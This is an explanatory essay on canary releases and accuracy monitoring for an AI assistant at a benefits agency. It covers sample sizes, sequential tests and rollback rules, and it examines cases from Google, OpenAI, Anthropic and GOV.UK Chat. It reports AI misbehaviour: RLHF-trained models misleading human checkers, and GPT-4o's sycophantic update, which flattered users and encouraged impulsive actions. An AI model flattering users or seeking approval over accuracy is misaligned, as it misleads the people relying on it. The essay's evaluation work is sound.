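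User ratings can favor the model that makes more factual errors. Suppose the incumbent answers 100 questions with "I can't find that on the official pages" and the candidate guesses instead, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Most users will prefer the guesses, because they notice when they get no answer but not when a confident answer is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect. Training on human approval made models more convincing but no more accurate, and people with a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong ones more often. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, although people who tried it in a live test had seemed to like it.

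Retention and follow-up questions have the same problem. A user who gets a false answer that looks complete leaves satisfied, but one who is correctly told that a detail is missing has to write again. Comments are still worth reading, especially ones like "the office told me something different", because staff can check them and add confirmed errors to the regression tests. Staff shouldn't use them to estimate an error rate, though.

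### Scoring live answers

To measure accuracy, the agency's staff mix answers from the canary and the control group and hide which version wrote each one. A judge scores every answer against the official pages as they stood when the assistant replied. People also label a random subset from each group so that staff can correct the judge's rates separately for the two versions.

The number of answers needed in each group depends on the incumbent's error rate p₁ and the higher rate p₂ that the agency wants to detect:

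answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a rise from 3.4% to 4.4%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0328 + 0.0421)/0.01², or about 5,900. With a 5% canary, an equal control group and every answer scored, the agency would wait this long:

| Questions | Rise to detect | Answers per group | Canary answers a day | Days |
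|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4% to 4.4% | 5,900 | 2,500 | 2.3 |
| Rare, in English | 15% to 19% | 1,400 | 200 | 7 |
| In other languages | 20% to 25% | 1,100 | 50 | 22 |

The overall result would arrive in under three days, but people who write in other languages could get worse answers for three weeks before the agency knew. The agency should therefore send the candidate a larger share of their questions. At 25%, with a control group of the same size, the candidate would answer 250 of these questions a day and the test would take under five days. The test needs 1,100 answers from the candidate either way, so running it faster doesn't expose more people unless labelling is slow. Staff then have to weight each slice by its share of traffic when calculating the overall rate.

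Using the remaining 95% of traffic as the control would reduce the canary answers needed for the overall test from 5,900 to about 3,400, but staff would have to score about 65,000 of the incumbent's answers. A control group of equal size is therefore usually better.

The waiting times in the table are too short for two reasons. Answers to the same user are related, and if each user sent three questions and the correlation between their answers were 0.1, the overall test would need about 7,000 answers per group. The formula also assumes perfect labels. With a judge that has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the flagged rate would rise only from 5.6% to 6.4%. Detecting that rise would take about 14,900 answers per group, or six days, even if the judge were equally accurate on both versions. In other languages, where judges may be weaker, people could label every answer from a 5% canary and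 its control. That is 100 answers a day, or about eight hours' work at five minutes each.

The agency can save time by having the incumbent also answer the canary's questions, out of users' sight, so that each question yields a pair of answers. Sadeghian and colleagues do something similar in the second stage of their canary, keeping the old model running for comparison while the new one serves all traffic. If 12% of the answers in other languages changed from right to wrong or the reverse, as they did in the release gate's test, about 370 pairs would be enough to detect the five-point rise, and a 5% canary would collect them in just over a week. The comparison works best for the first question in a conversation, since later questions respond to the candidate's answers.

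### How long each stage lasts

Teams tend to choose the length of a stage by habit. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year, each with four stages that lasted about six days on average. In 2015, staff used more than 300 sequences of traffic percentages. They waited about as long at 5% as at 50%, although the two stages serve different purposes.

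Xu and colleagues recommend passing quickly through the small shares, which only limit damage, and spending at least a week at an equal split. The variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], where q is the share of traffic on the new version, so a 5–95 split has over five times the variance of a 50–50 split. Running for a full week also includes more people who visit rarely, which reduces the bias towards heavy users in a single day's results. Steps above 50% need a day or less, mainly to check that the servers can handle the load.

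They also argue that a long wait at a small share of traffic can do more harm than a short one at a large share. If a change reduced revenue by 1%, running it for two weeks at 10% of traffic would lose as much revenue as 1.4 days at full traffic, without revealing the loss. Running it for two days at 50% would reveal the loss and lose only as much as one day at full traffic.

That argument applies less well to factual accuracy. LinkedIn automatically records clicks and revenue for every user, but the agency needs human labels, and a larger canary doesn't produce more labels. A wrong answer about a deadline can also cost someone a payment that a later correction won't restore. No single share of traffic suits every service. When Sadeghian and colleagues sent 10% of items to the new model instead of 20%, the overall result improved on one data stream and got worse on another.

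The agency might use this plan:

| Stage | Share on the candidate | Shortest length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and volunteers | None of the public's other questions | 3 days | No unexplained serious error, and a successful rehearsal of the way back |
| Canary | 5% in English, 25% in other languages | 1 week | No detected decline in any slice |
| Half | 50% | 1 week | Any worsening within the margin in every slice |
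| Nearly full | 95% | 1 month | No serious problem in late complaints or appeals |

"No detected decline" is a sufficient standard for the canary, though it would be too weak for a release gate, because this candidate has already passed the gate and the canary mainly has to catch large faults that the earlier tests missed. After a week at 50% of traffic, with every answer accurately scored, the upper limit on the change in error rate for a candidate as good as the current model would typically be about 0.7 points for rare questions and 1.6 points for other languages, both within the gate's two-point margins.

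Xu and colleagues call the last 5% of traffic left on the incumbent a long-term holdout. They warn that most such holdouts end without anyone learning anything, so the agency should have a reason for keeping one. Here, the holdout helps the agency catch errors that take weeks to surface and keeps the incumbent working in case the agency has to go back to it.

### Checking the results every day

Engineers should check the canary's results every morning, but ordinary significance tests assume a single look at a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra look gives random variation another chance to produce a significant result. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount McPherson's calculation that ten looks at the 5% level give a false-alarm rate of about 19%. Testing at the 1.07% level each time brings the overall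 rate back to 5%.

The false positive rate rises with more looks at the data. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, it reaches 37% after 100 equally spaced looks and 53% after 1,000. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), running the usual test continuously on simulated surveys with no real effect produced a false positive in about 35% of cases by the 2,500th respondent.

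Group-sequential boundaries solve the problem for a planned number of looks by demanding stronger evidence at each. The test statistic z is the difference between the two error rates divided by its standard error, and a single two-sided test at the 5% level requires it to exceed 1.96. For three looks, the Pocock rule requires 2.289 every time, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule requires a great deal at first and little extra at the end. Suppose the agency looks after every 2,000 answers per group:

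| Answers per group | Incumbent wrong | Candidate wrong | z | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 68 | 95 | 2.16 | 2.289 | 3.471 |
| 4,000 | 136 | 160 | 1.42 | 2.289 | 2.454 |
| 6,000 | 204 | 226 | 1.08 | 2.289 | 2.004 |

An engineer using 1.96 would have withdrawn the candidate on the first day. Under either rule, the candidate stays and the apparent harm fades. Pocock's rule suits a canary better if the main concern is a large fault, because its threshold at the first look is a rise of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 for O'Brien–Fleming. If labels arrive late and the looks don't happen when planned, engineers can recalculate the boundaries with a method called alpha spending, as long as nobody timed a look based on the results.

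Always-valid tests drop the planned looks altogether. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, start from a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit a range of possible differences with how well they fit no difference. For large samples, it is approximately

Λ = √[V/(V + τ²)] × exp[τ²d² / (2V(V + τ²))]

Here *d* is the observed difference in error rates, *V* is the square of its standard error, and *τ* is roughly the size of difference the agency expects. If the versions are equally good, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. The chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The agency can therefore check Λ after every answer and act when it reaches 20. On the first day in the table, with *τ* set to one percentage point, Λ is only 2.8.

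The always-valid test can need more answers than a single ordinary test. If the observed rise held steady at one percentage point, from 3.4% to 4.4%, the ordinary test would become significant at about 2,900 answers per group and the always-valid test at about 6,900. Johari and colleagues likewise found, on data from over 40,000 commercial experiments, that their always-valid test could need two to three times the sample of a fixed test planned with the right effect size. When the planner had misjudged the effect by 30% to 50%, their test was usually quicker. All three researchers had ties to Optimizely, which sells experiment software, but the comparison is plausible because a fixed test can't stop early when the effect is larger than expected. If the candidate's error rate jumped to 10%, the always-valid test would typically stop after about 570 answers per group, or less than six hours.

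The same mathematics gives a confidence sequence, in which staff can recalculate the range for the true difference after each answer. With 95% probability, every range in the sequence contains the true difference. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an Adobe service that uses confidence sequences so that customers can watch their experiments continuously.

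*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) applies the method to canaries at Netflix. The test stops when it finds a difference or can show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the engineers chose. In one release, videos took longer to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. The previous method would have needed half an hour or more. Netflix can be this fast because every device automatically reports whether a video started, but the agency's test can run only as fast as its labels arrive.

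### When to go back

Many teams write a simpler rollback rule, such as "go back if the candidate is more than one point worse today". With 2,500 answers a day in each group, that rule would reject an equally good candidate on about one day in 40, and would have a 17% chance of doing so within a week. A five-point rule for other languages, with 50 answers a day in each group, would reject an equally good candidate on 27% of days and almost certainly within two weeks. A rollback margin therefore needs a minimum number of labelled answers and one of the sequential tests.

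Sadeghian and colleagues use a margin without such a test, and they acknowledge that repeated checks raise the number of false rollbacks. When they added their canary to a policy that otherwise released every retrained model at once, it triggered up to 57 rollbacks in a run, and many of the rejected models would have helped. Two of their other rules would suit the agency. If labels stop arriving for too long, the system returns to the old model instead of leaving an unmeasured one in service. It does the same if the new model finishes the canary neither clearly worse nor clearly better. However, an agency that wants a cheaper model of equal accuracy would replace this second rule with its margin.

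The agency also needs an absolute limit. In an invented insurance case that Răduță and colleagues use to illustrate their system, a new version entered its canary with a correctness score of 0.88, up from 0.72 but still below the insurer's target of 0.90. It would have passed if it had been compared only with the incumbent.

A single answer can also justify pausing the rollout. If two people agree that an answer would make someone miss a deadline, staff should find out within hours whether other users received it. They should also check the control group, because the incumbent model gives such answers too, and going back to it might not help.

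Engineers should test switching back to the incumbent before they need to do it. During the staff stage, they should switch everyone back and time how long it takes. They have to restore the incumbent's prompt, search index and groundedness threshold along with the model, and keep enough computing capacity for it to handle all 50,000 questions a day. If a user is in the middle of a conversation, it is safer to start a new one and tell them why, since the incumbent would otherwise continue from the candidate's mistakes. Switching back doesn't correct what people have already read, so the agency should store enough information to contact signed-in users who received a serious error.

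### News and supplier changes during the ramp

A random control group keeps the comparison fair when events change what people ask, because both groups receive the new questions. But combining results from different stages can still mislead if the canary has grown relative to the control group. Suppose both versions get 3% of answers wrong on Monday, when the canary has 5% of traffic, and 6% on Tuesday, when a new benefit starts and the canary grows to 25%. Over the two days, the candidate's error rate is 5.5% and that of everyone else is 4.3%, only because the candidate answered a larger share of its questions on Tuesday. A control group that grew in step with the canary would also show 5.5%. An even simpler solution is to avoid enlarging the canary on the day a new benefit starts.

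Changing traffic also complicates tests based on how fast errors arrive. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) deals with event rates that vary over time. The underlying idea is that if two groups are the same size and their versions are equally good, the next wrong answer is equally likely to come from either group at any time of day. A long run of errors from the canary is therefore evidence against the candidate, even on a day when both groups make twice as many errors as usual.

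Randomisation gives less protection when an outside supplier changes the model. If the supplier updates the model behind the incumbent, the control group is no longer a fixed baseline, and if it updates the candidate, the results from before and after the update come from different systems. The agency should request fixed versions, record the model's identifier with every answer, and put the same 500 questions to both versions each night. If about five answers usually change from right to wrong between one night and the next, and one night 40 do, something has changed even if the identifier hasn't. Staff should then pause the ramp, look for the cause, and restart the comparison if the model changed. They should also check when the supplier will withdraw the incumbent, because the agency can't roll back to it after that date, and a month-long holdout has to begin at least a month before then.

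### Whether to tell the people in the canary

The argument for running a canary without users' consent is that the agency would otherwise give the candidate to everyone at once. The candidate has passed its gate, so there is no good reason to think the canary group is worse off than the control group, which also gets wrong answers. Asking for consent would replace the random sample with volunteers, and the agency would learn less about the people most likely to be harmed.

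However, people who depend on benefits can't take their questions to a competitor, and the agency chooses at random which of them bear the risk of an unproven version. Oversampling strengthens this objection, because people who write in other languages would be five times as likely to be in the canary. Facebook drew strong criticism in 2014 when people learned that it had altered the emotional tone of the posts shown to nearly 700,000 users to study their moods. The agency's users, unlike Facebook's, stand to gain from a better assistant, but neither group had a chance to refuse.

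The dispute is partly about what people need to know. Telling someone "you are in the test group" could make that person check answers more carefully and distort the comparison. The agency could instead tell all users that it is testing a new version, that answers may come from either version, and that a person is available by telephone. This would distort the comparison much less, because both groups would see the same notice. The agency could also reasonably let users stay with the current version. It would have to offer that choice before assigning anyone and exclude those who take it from both groups, since otherwise the most cautious users would all end up in the control group.

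## Four releases and what their checks caught or missed

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had several of these steps in place when their systems gave the public faulty answers in 2024 and 2025. The British government's GOV.UK Chat had its accuracy problem while only a small invited group was using it, and its general release came more than two years later. All four organisations have published their own accounts, which describe the tests in more detail than outsiders could have discovered but often omit the figures needed to judge those tests.

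### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. Google ran them as an experiment for about a year, according to 9to5Google (2024), before releasing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reports that the company expected to reach hundreds of millions of people by the following week.

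Google's *AI Overviews*, an explanation posted about two weeks after the search feature of that name launched, describes earlier tests in which testers tried to provoke bad answers (red-teaming), evaluations of answers to samples of typical queries, and trials on a share of live searches. Google found the overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web page, but gave no error rate for either.

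Soon after the launch, people began sharing absurd overviews on social media. Someone had asked how many rocks to eat, and the overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Another overview drew on a forum post that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google said many of the screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant.

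The overview about rocks was faithful to its source, so it would have passed a groundedness threshold. Google had built the feature to show only information that top search results supported, which works badly when hardly anyone has written seriously about a subject, a situation Google calls a "data void". Neither Google's samples of typical queries nor its live trial could have included the rocks question, because practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread. The launch also prompted new kinds of question, some apparently meant to produce errors.

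Google left the feature running and had made more than a dozen changes by the time it posted its explanation. It restricted satire and forum posts as sources, blocked overviews for more nonsensical questions, and tightened its rules for health questions. It reported that overviews had broken its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it doesn't measure factual accuracy, and it counts each query once no matter how many people typed it.

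The best outside measurement of accuracy came in 2026 from Oumi, an AI company working for *The New York Times*. It put 4,326 questions from SimpleQA to Google before and after a change of model. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the first two rows of this table, and the third follows from them:

| | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
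|---|---|---|
| Correct overviews | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| All overviews that were both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

The newer model cut wrong answers by two fifths, but people could confirm fewer of its answers by following the links. The change would have passed a gate based on accuracy alone, but not one that also required no loss of groundedness.

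The Decoder reports that Google replied that the study had "serious holes". According to Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers*, the company also pointed to faults in SimpleQA. That objection has some merit, since Haas and colleagues raised one model's score by 4.4 points just by cleaning up the test's references. If bad references lowered the overviews' score by as much, their true error rate in February was nearer 5% than 9%. But both rounds used the same test, so faulty references are unlikely to explain the change between them.

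Estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour are less reliable because they multiply the error rate by the total number of Google searches. Not every search produces an overview, and SimpleQA's questions are harder than most questions people look up.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI did not report that it also got more facts wrong.

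The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes four kinds of check. The company ran the model on stored test questions, had experienced staff try it, checked it for safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of people. Results on the stored questions generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the experienced staff felt the model was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems.

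OpenAI launched the new version because its measurements were good, even though a few people were uneasy about it. It later called this the wrong decision. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

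The case is relevant to accuracy because OpenAI also had tests for hallucination, and used them more to track progress than to block a launch. A candidate model that made up more facts might also have been released. OpenAI has since committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even if it can't measure them perfectly.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that OpenAI had added to the update's training signals. A model that has learned to win users' approval will probably get good ratings, so a longer canary with the same measures would presumably have looked just as good. An agency could make the same mistake by adjusting its prompt until a judge approves of the answers and then using that judge in its release gate. A second judge, or people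 who have not seen the first judge's labels, would provide a fairer test.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model sycophantic. An agency that tests a new prompt and a new search index separately still has to test them together.

A sycophantic model can also make factual errors by agreeing with a user's false statement. An evaluation set with enough questions based on false premises could reveal this, but it would not catch a model that praises a foolish plan without making any false claim.

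OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its process and planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

Answers can get worse without a new model. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models overlapped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these dates:

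| Fault | Began | Models | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for much longer texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix started 4 September and reached Anthropic's own services by 16 September |
| A wrong setting produced out-of-place characters, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| New code sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

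A workaround for another fault had hidden the third one since December 2024. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and then choosing among the likely ones. Some steps of the calculation ran at higher precision than others, so they could give different results for which word was likeliest, and that word was sometimes left out of the choice. Engineers added the workaround to deal with this, then removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed the third fault, which was in a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest words that sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, so a regression test that ran once could easily have missed the fault.

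Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread requests across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but engineers did not immediately connect the rise to the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, up from 0.8% at the start. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Someone who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing unusual.

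Anthropic had been using benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canaries. Its evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules protected users but slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

The agency's numbers show how hard a fault like the first one is to see in an average. Suppose a misrouted question is 20 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer:

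| Share of questions misrouted | Overall error rate | Answers needed per group to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | |
| 0.8% | 3.56% | about 206,000 |
| 16% | 6.6% | about 720 |

If the agency had recorded which type of server gave each answer and compared the two types, about 40 answers from each would have been enough to detect a 20-point difference. Recording only the model's identifier would not have helped, because both types ran the same model. At the 0.8% rate, about four questions in a nightly check of 500 would have gone to the wrong servers. If the check ran as one long session, all 500 could have gone there, or none.

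Anthropic has since built evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that handle users' requests. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. The first fault had lasted about six weeks. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the matter as resolved on 17 September, although according to the postmortem the routing fix was still rolling out to customers on Amazon Bedrock. Misrouting there had peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

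The postmortem includes no estimate of how many answers became false. Text can be corrupted or lower in quality without being factually wrong, so the case is better evidence about detecting a decline in quality than about the decline's effect on accuracy.

### GOV.UK Chat, 2023 to 2026

The British government's assistant had the slowest rollout. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of about two weeks each. The first three were internal, the fourth involved a dozen users, and 1,000 were invited to the fifth. The team evaluated the results of each phase before deciding on the next.

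| Stage | People | Model | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited trial, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | GPT-3.5 | 80% (76% was the "earliest benchmark") |
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Improving, no figure |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No separate figure |
| Decision to widen access, March 2026 | | Claude | 90% |
| Unpublicised release in the app, 26 March to 14 May 2026 | More than 7,800 | Claude | Same level as the recent pilot |
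| Official launch to all app users, 14 May 2026 | | | No new figure |

The two early figures come from different sources. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, Vallance (2024) put accuracy in the November 2023 test at 80%. The Government Digital Service reported 76% but gave no date. An earlier prototype or a stricter definition could explain the difference.

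In the 2023 trial, experts assessed a sample of answers and found them below the standard needed for an official site. The assistant also made up a few answers, mostly to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the warnings about mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The system could not answer some questions because the relevant page was too long to process, so engineers later split the pages into sections.

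Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes the next stage, a pilot linked from selected business pages. A waiting list controlled how many people could use it, and tax specialists scored answers as the system changed. The team manually reviewed 1,084 questions and answers from the pilot and found that people sometimes got no answer because of how they had phrased the question. It changed the assistant to ask users what they meant.

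Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record of the system, limited the app pilot to 2,000 users and four weeks. It names the director of products and services as the senior responsible owner. In December 2025, the Government Digital Service (2025) announced that it would release the assistant in the app and then on the website. Its posts about these stages give no pass mark, but its engineers aimed for every change to improve at least one of their six criteria without worsening any other. This aim resembles the "no worsening" rule for groups of users.

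The assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer. The Government Digital Service credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better underlying models. Much stronger models became available during the more than two years it waited, so staged release was not the only cause.

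Users' opinions hardly changed in that time. In the first trial, nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the assistant useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the later app survey, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. That survey apparently had only 45 responses, so its margin of error is about 14 points, but nothing in it suggests that users noticed accuracy rising by ten points or more.

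The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that people asked more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks between the unpublicised release and the official launch. At 90% accuracy, up to 1,500 answers would have been inaccurate, though many of them would have been incomplete rather than false. The app had 563,000 registered users at the official launch, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so the agency had first tried the assistant on a small fraction of them.

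Outsiders soon found errors. LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, describes a test in May in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When asked whether capital gains tax applied to giving a house to a sister, the assistant replied that none would arise, although such a gift can be taxable. When someone with a £33,000 pension asked about a heating payment, it began by saying that they need not pay anything back, which is true only if their total income stays within £35,000. The answer did advise checking, but the invented agency's raters would probably mark it wrong if a reader could easily miss the condition.

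LITRG's results, from a much smaller sample, suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%. Tax is among the subjects people ask about most, so it should have its own accuracy figure beside the official average. In August, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the assistant experimental and described a welcome screen that tells people to check its answers.

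### Which step could have caught each fault

| Fault | Step that could have caught it | What that step needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews based on jokes | Evaluation set | Questions with few serious sources |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Release gate | A sycophancy test, or a way for testers to delay the launch |
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | Checks on live traffic | Results for each type of server |
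| GOV.UK Chat's early inaccuracy | Small trial, which did catch it | Experts to label the answers |

This table was much easier to write in hindsight, since nobody at Google could have listed every silly question, and a test about eating rocks would have looked eccentric before May 2024. But the broader category was foreseeable, and staff could have collected questions for which the top results were satire or forum posts. If one in 50 of those questions produced an absurd overview, testing 150 would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one such overview.

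OpenAI's testers also look wiser in hindsight. In its account, OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 90% of the bad ones and half of the good ones, then an update they object to has a one in six chance of being bad. That would justify a few days of further testing, but not an automatic rejection.

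Comparing servers is an obvious check once you know the servers differed. Before they knew this, Anthropic's engineers could also have divided requests by hardware, length, region or software version. With so many comparisons, some would have looked bad by chance, so the engineers would have had to repeat any suspicious one on new requests.

Hindsight can distort the British case in the opposite way, because when a cautious release goes fairly well, all of the caution looks necessary. Nobody knows how much harm a wider release of an assistant with 80% accuracy would have done in 2024, or how many people it would have spared a long telephone wait. The strongest evidence for the approach is that experts labelled the answers, so the team knew about the inaccuracy while only invited users were exposed to it.

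### Failures that organisations don't publish

The three companies' faults were unusually easy for users to notice and share in screenshots: advice about eating rocks, excessive flattery and Thai characters in an English sentence. Ordinary factual errors are harder to notice. A wrong deadline for a benefit claim, for example, looks just like a correct one. Published cases therefore probably under-represent these errors, which are the kind an accuracy test is meant to find.

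Organisations also choose what to explain. Anthropic wrote that it does not usually share this much technical detail about its systems, but did so this time because of the scope and complexity of the faults. Successful checks leave even less of a public record. If release gates stopped 19 bad candidates out of 20, outsiders might read about the one that got through and never hear of the others. A few published failures can therefore show how a check goes wrong, but readers can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

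Some failures become public only because outsiders keep asking about them. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, is based on the group's six-month investigation of an AI tool that summarises asylum cases for the British Home Office. Two members of Parliament helped with the investigation. Spot checks of the tool in use found higher error rates than the pilot had, and specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The asylum seekers could not report mistakes because nobody told them that AI had summarised their cases.
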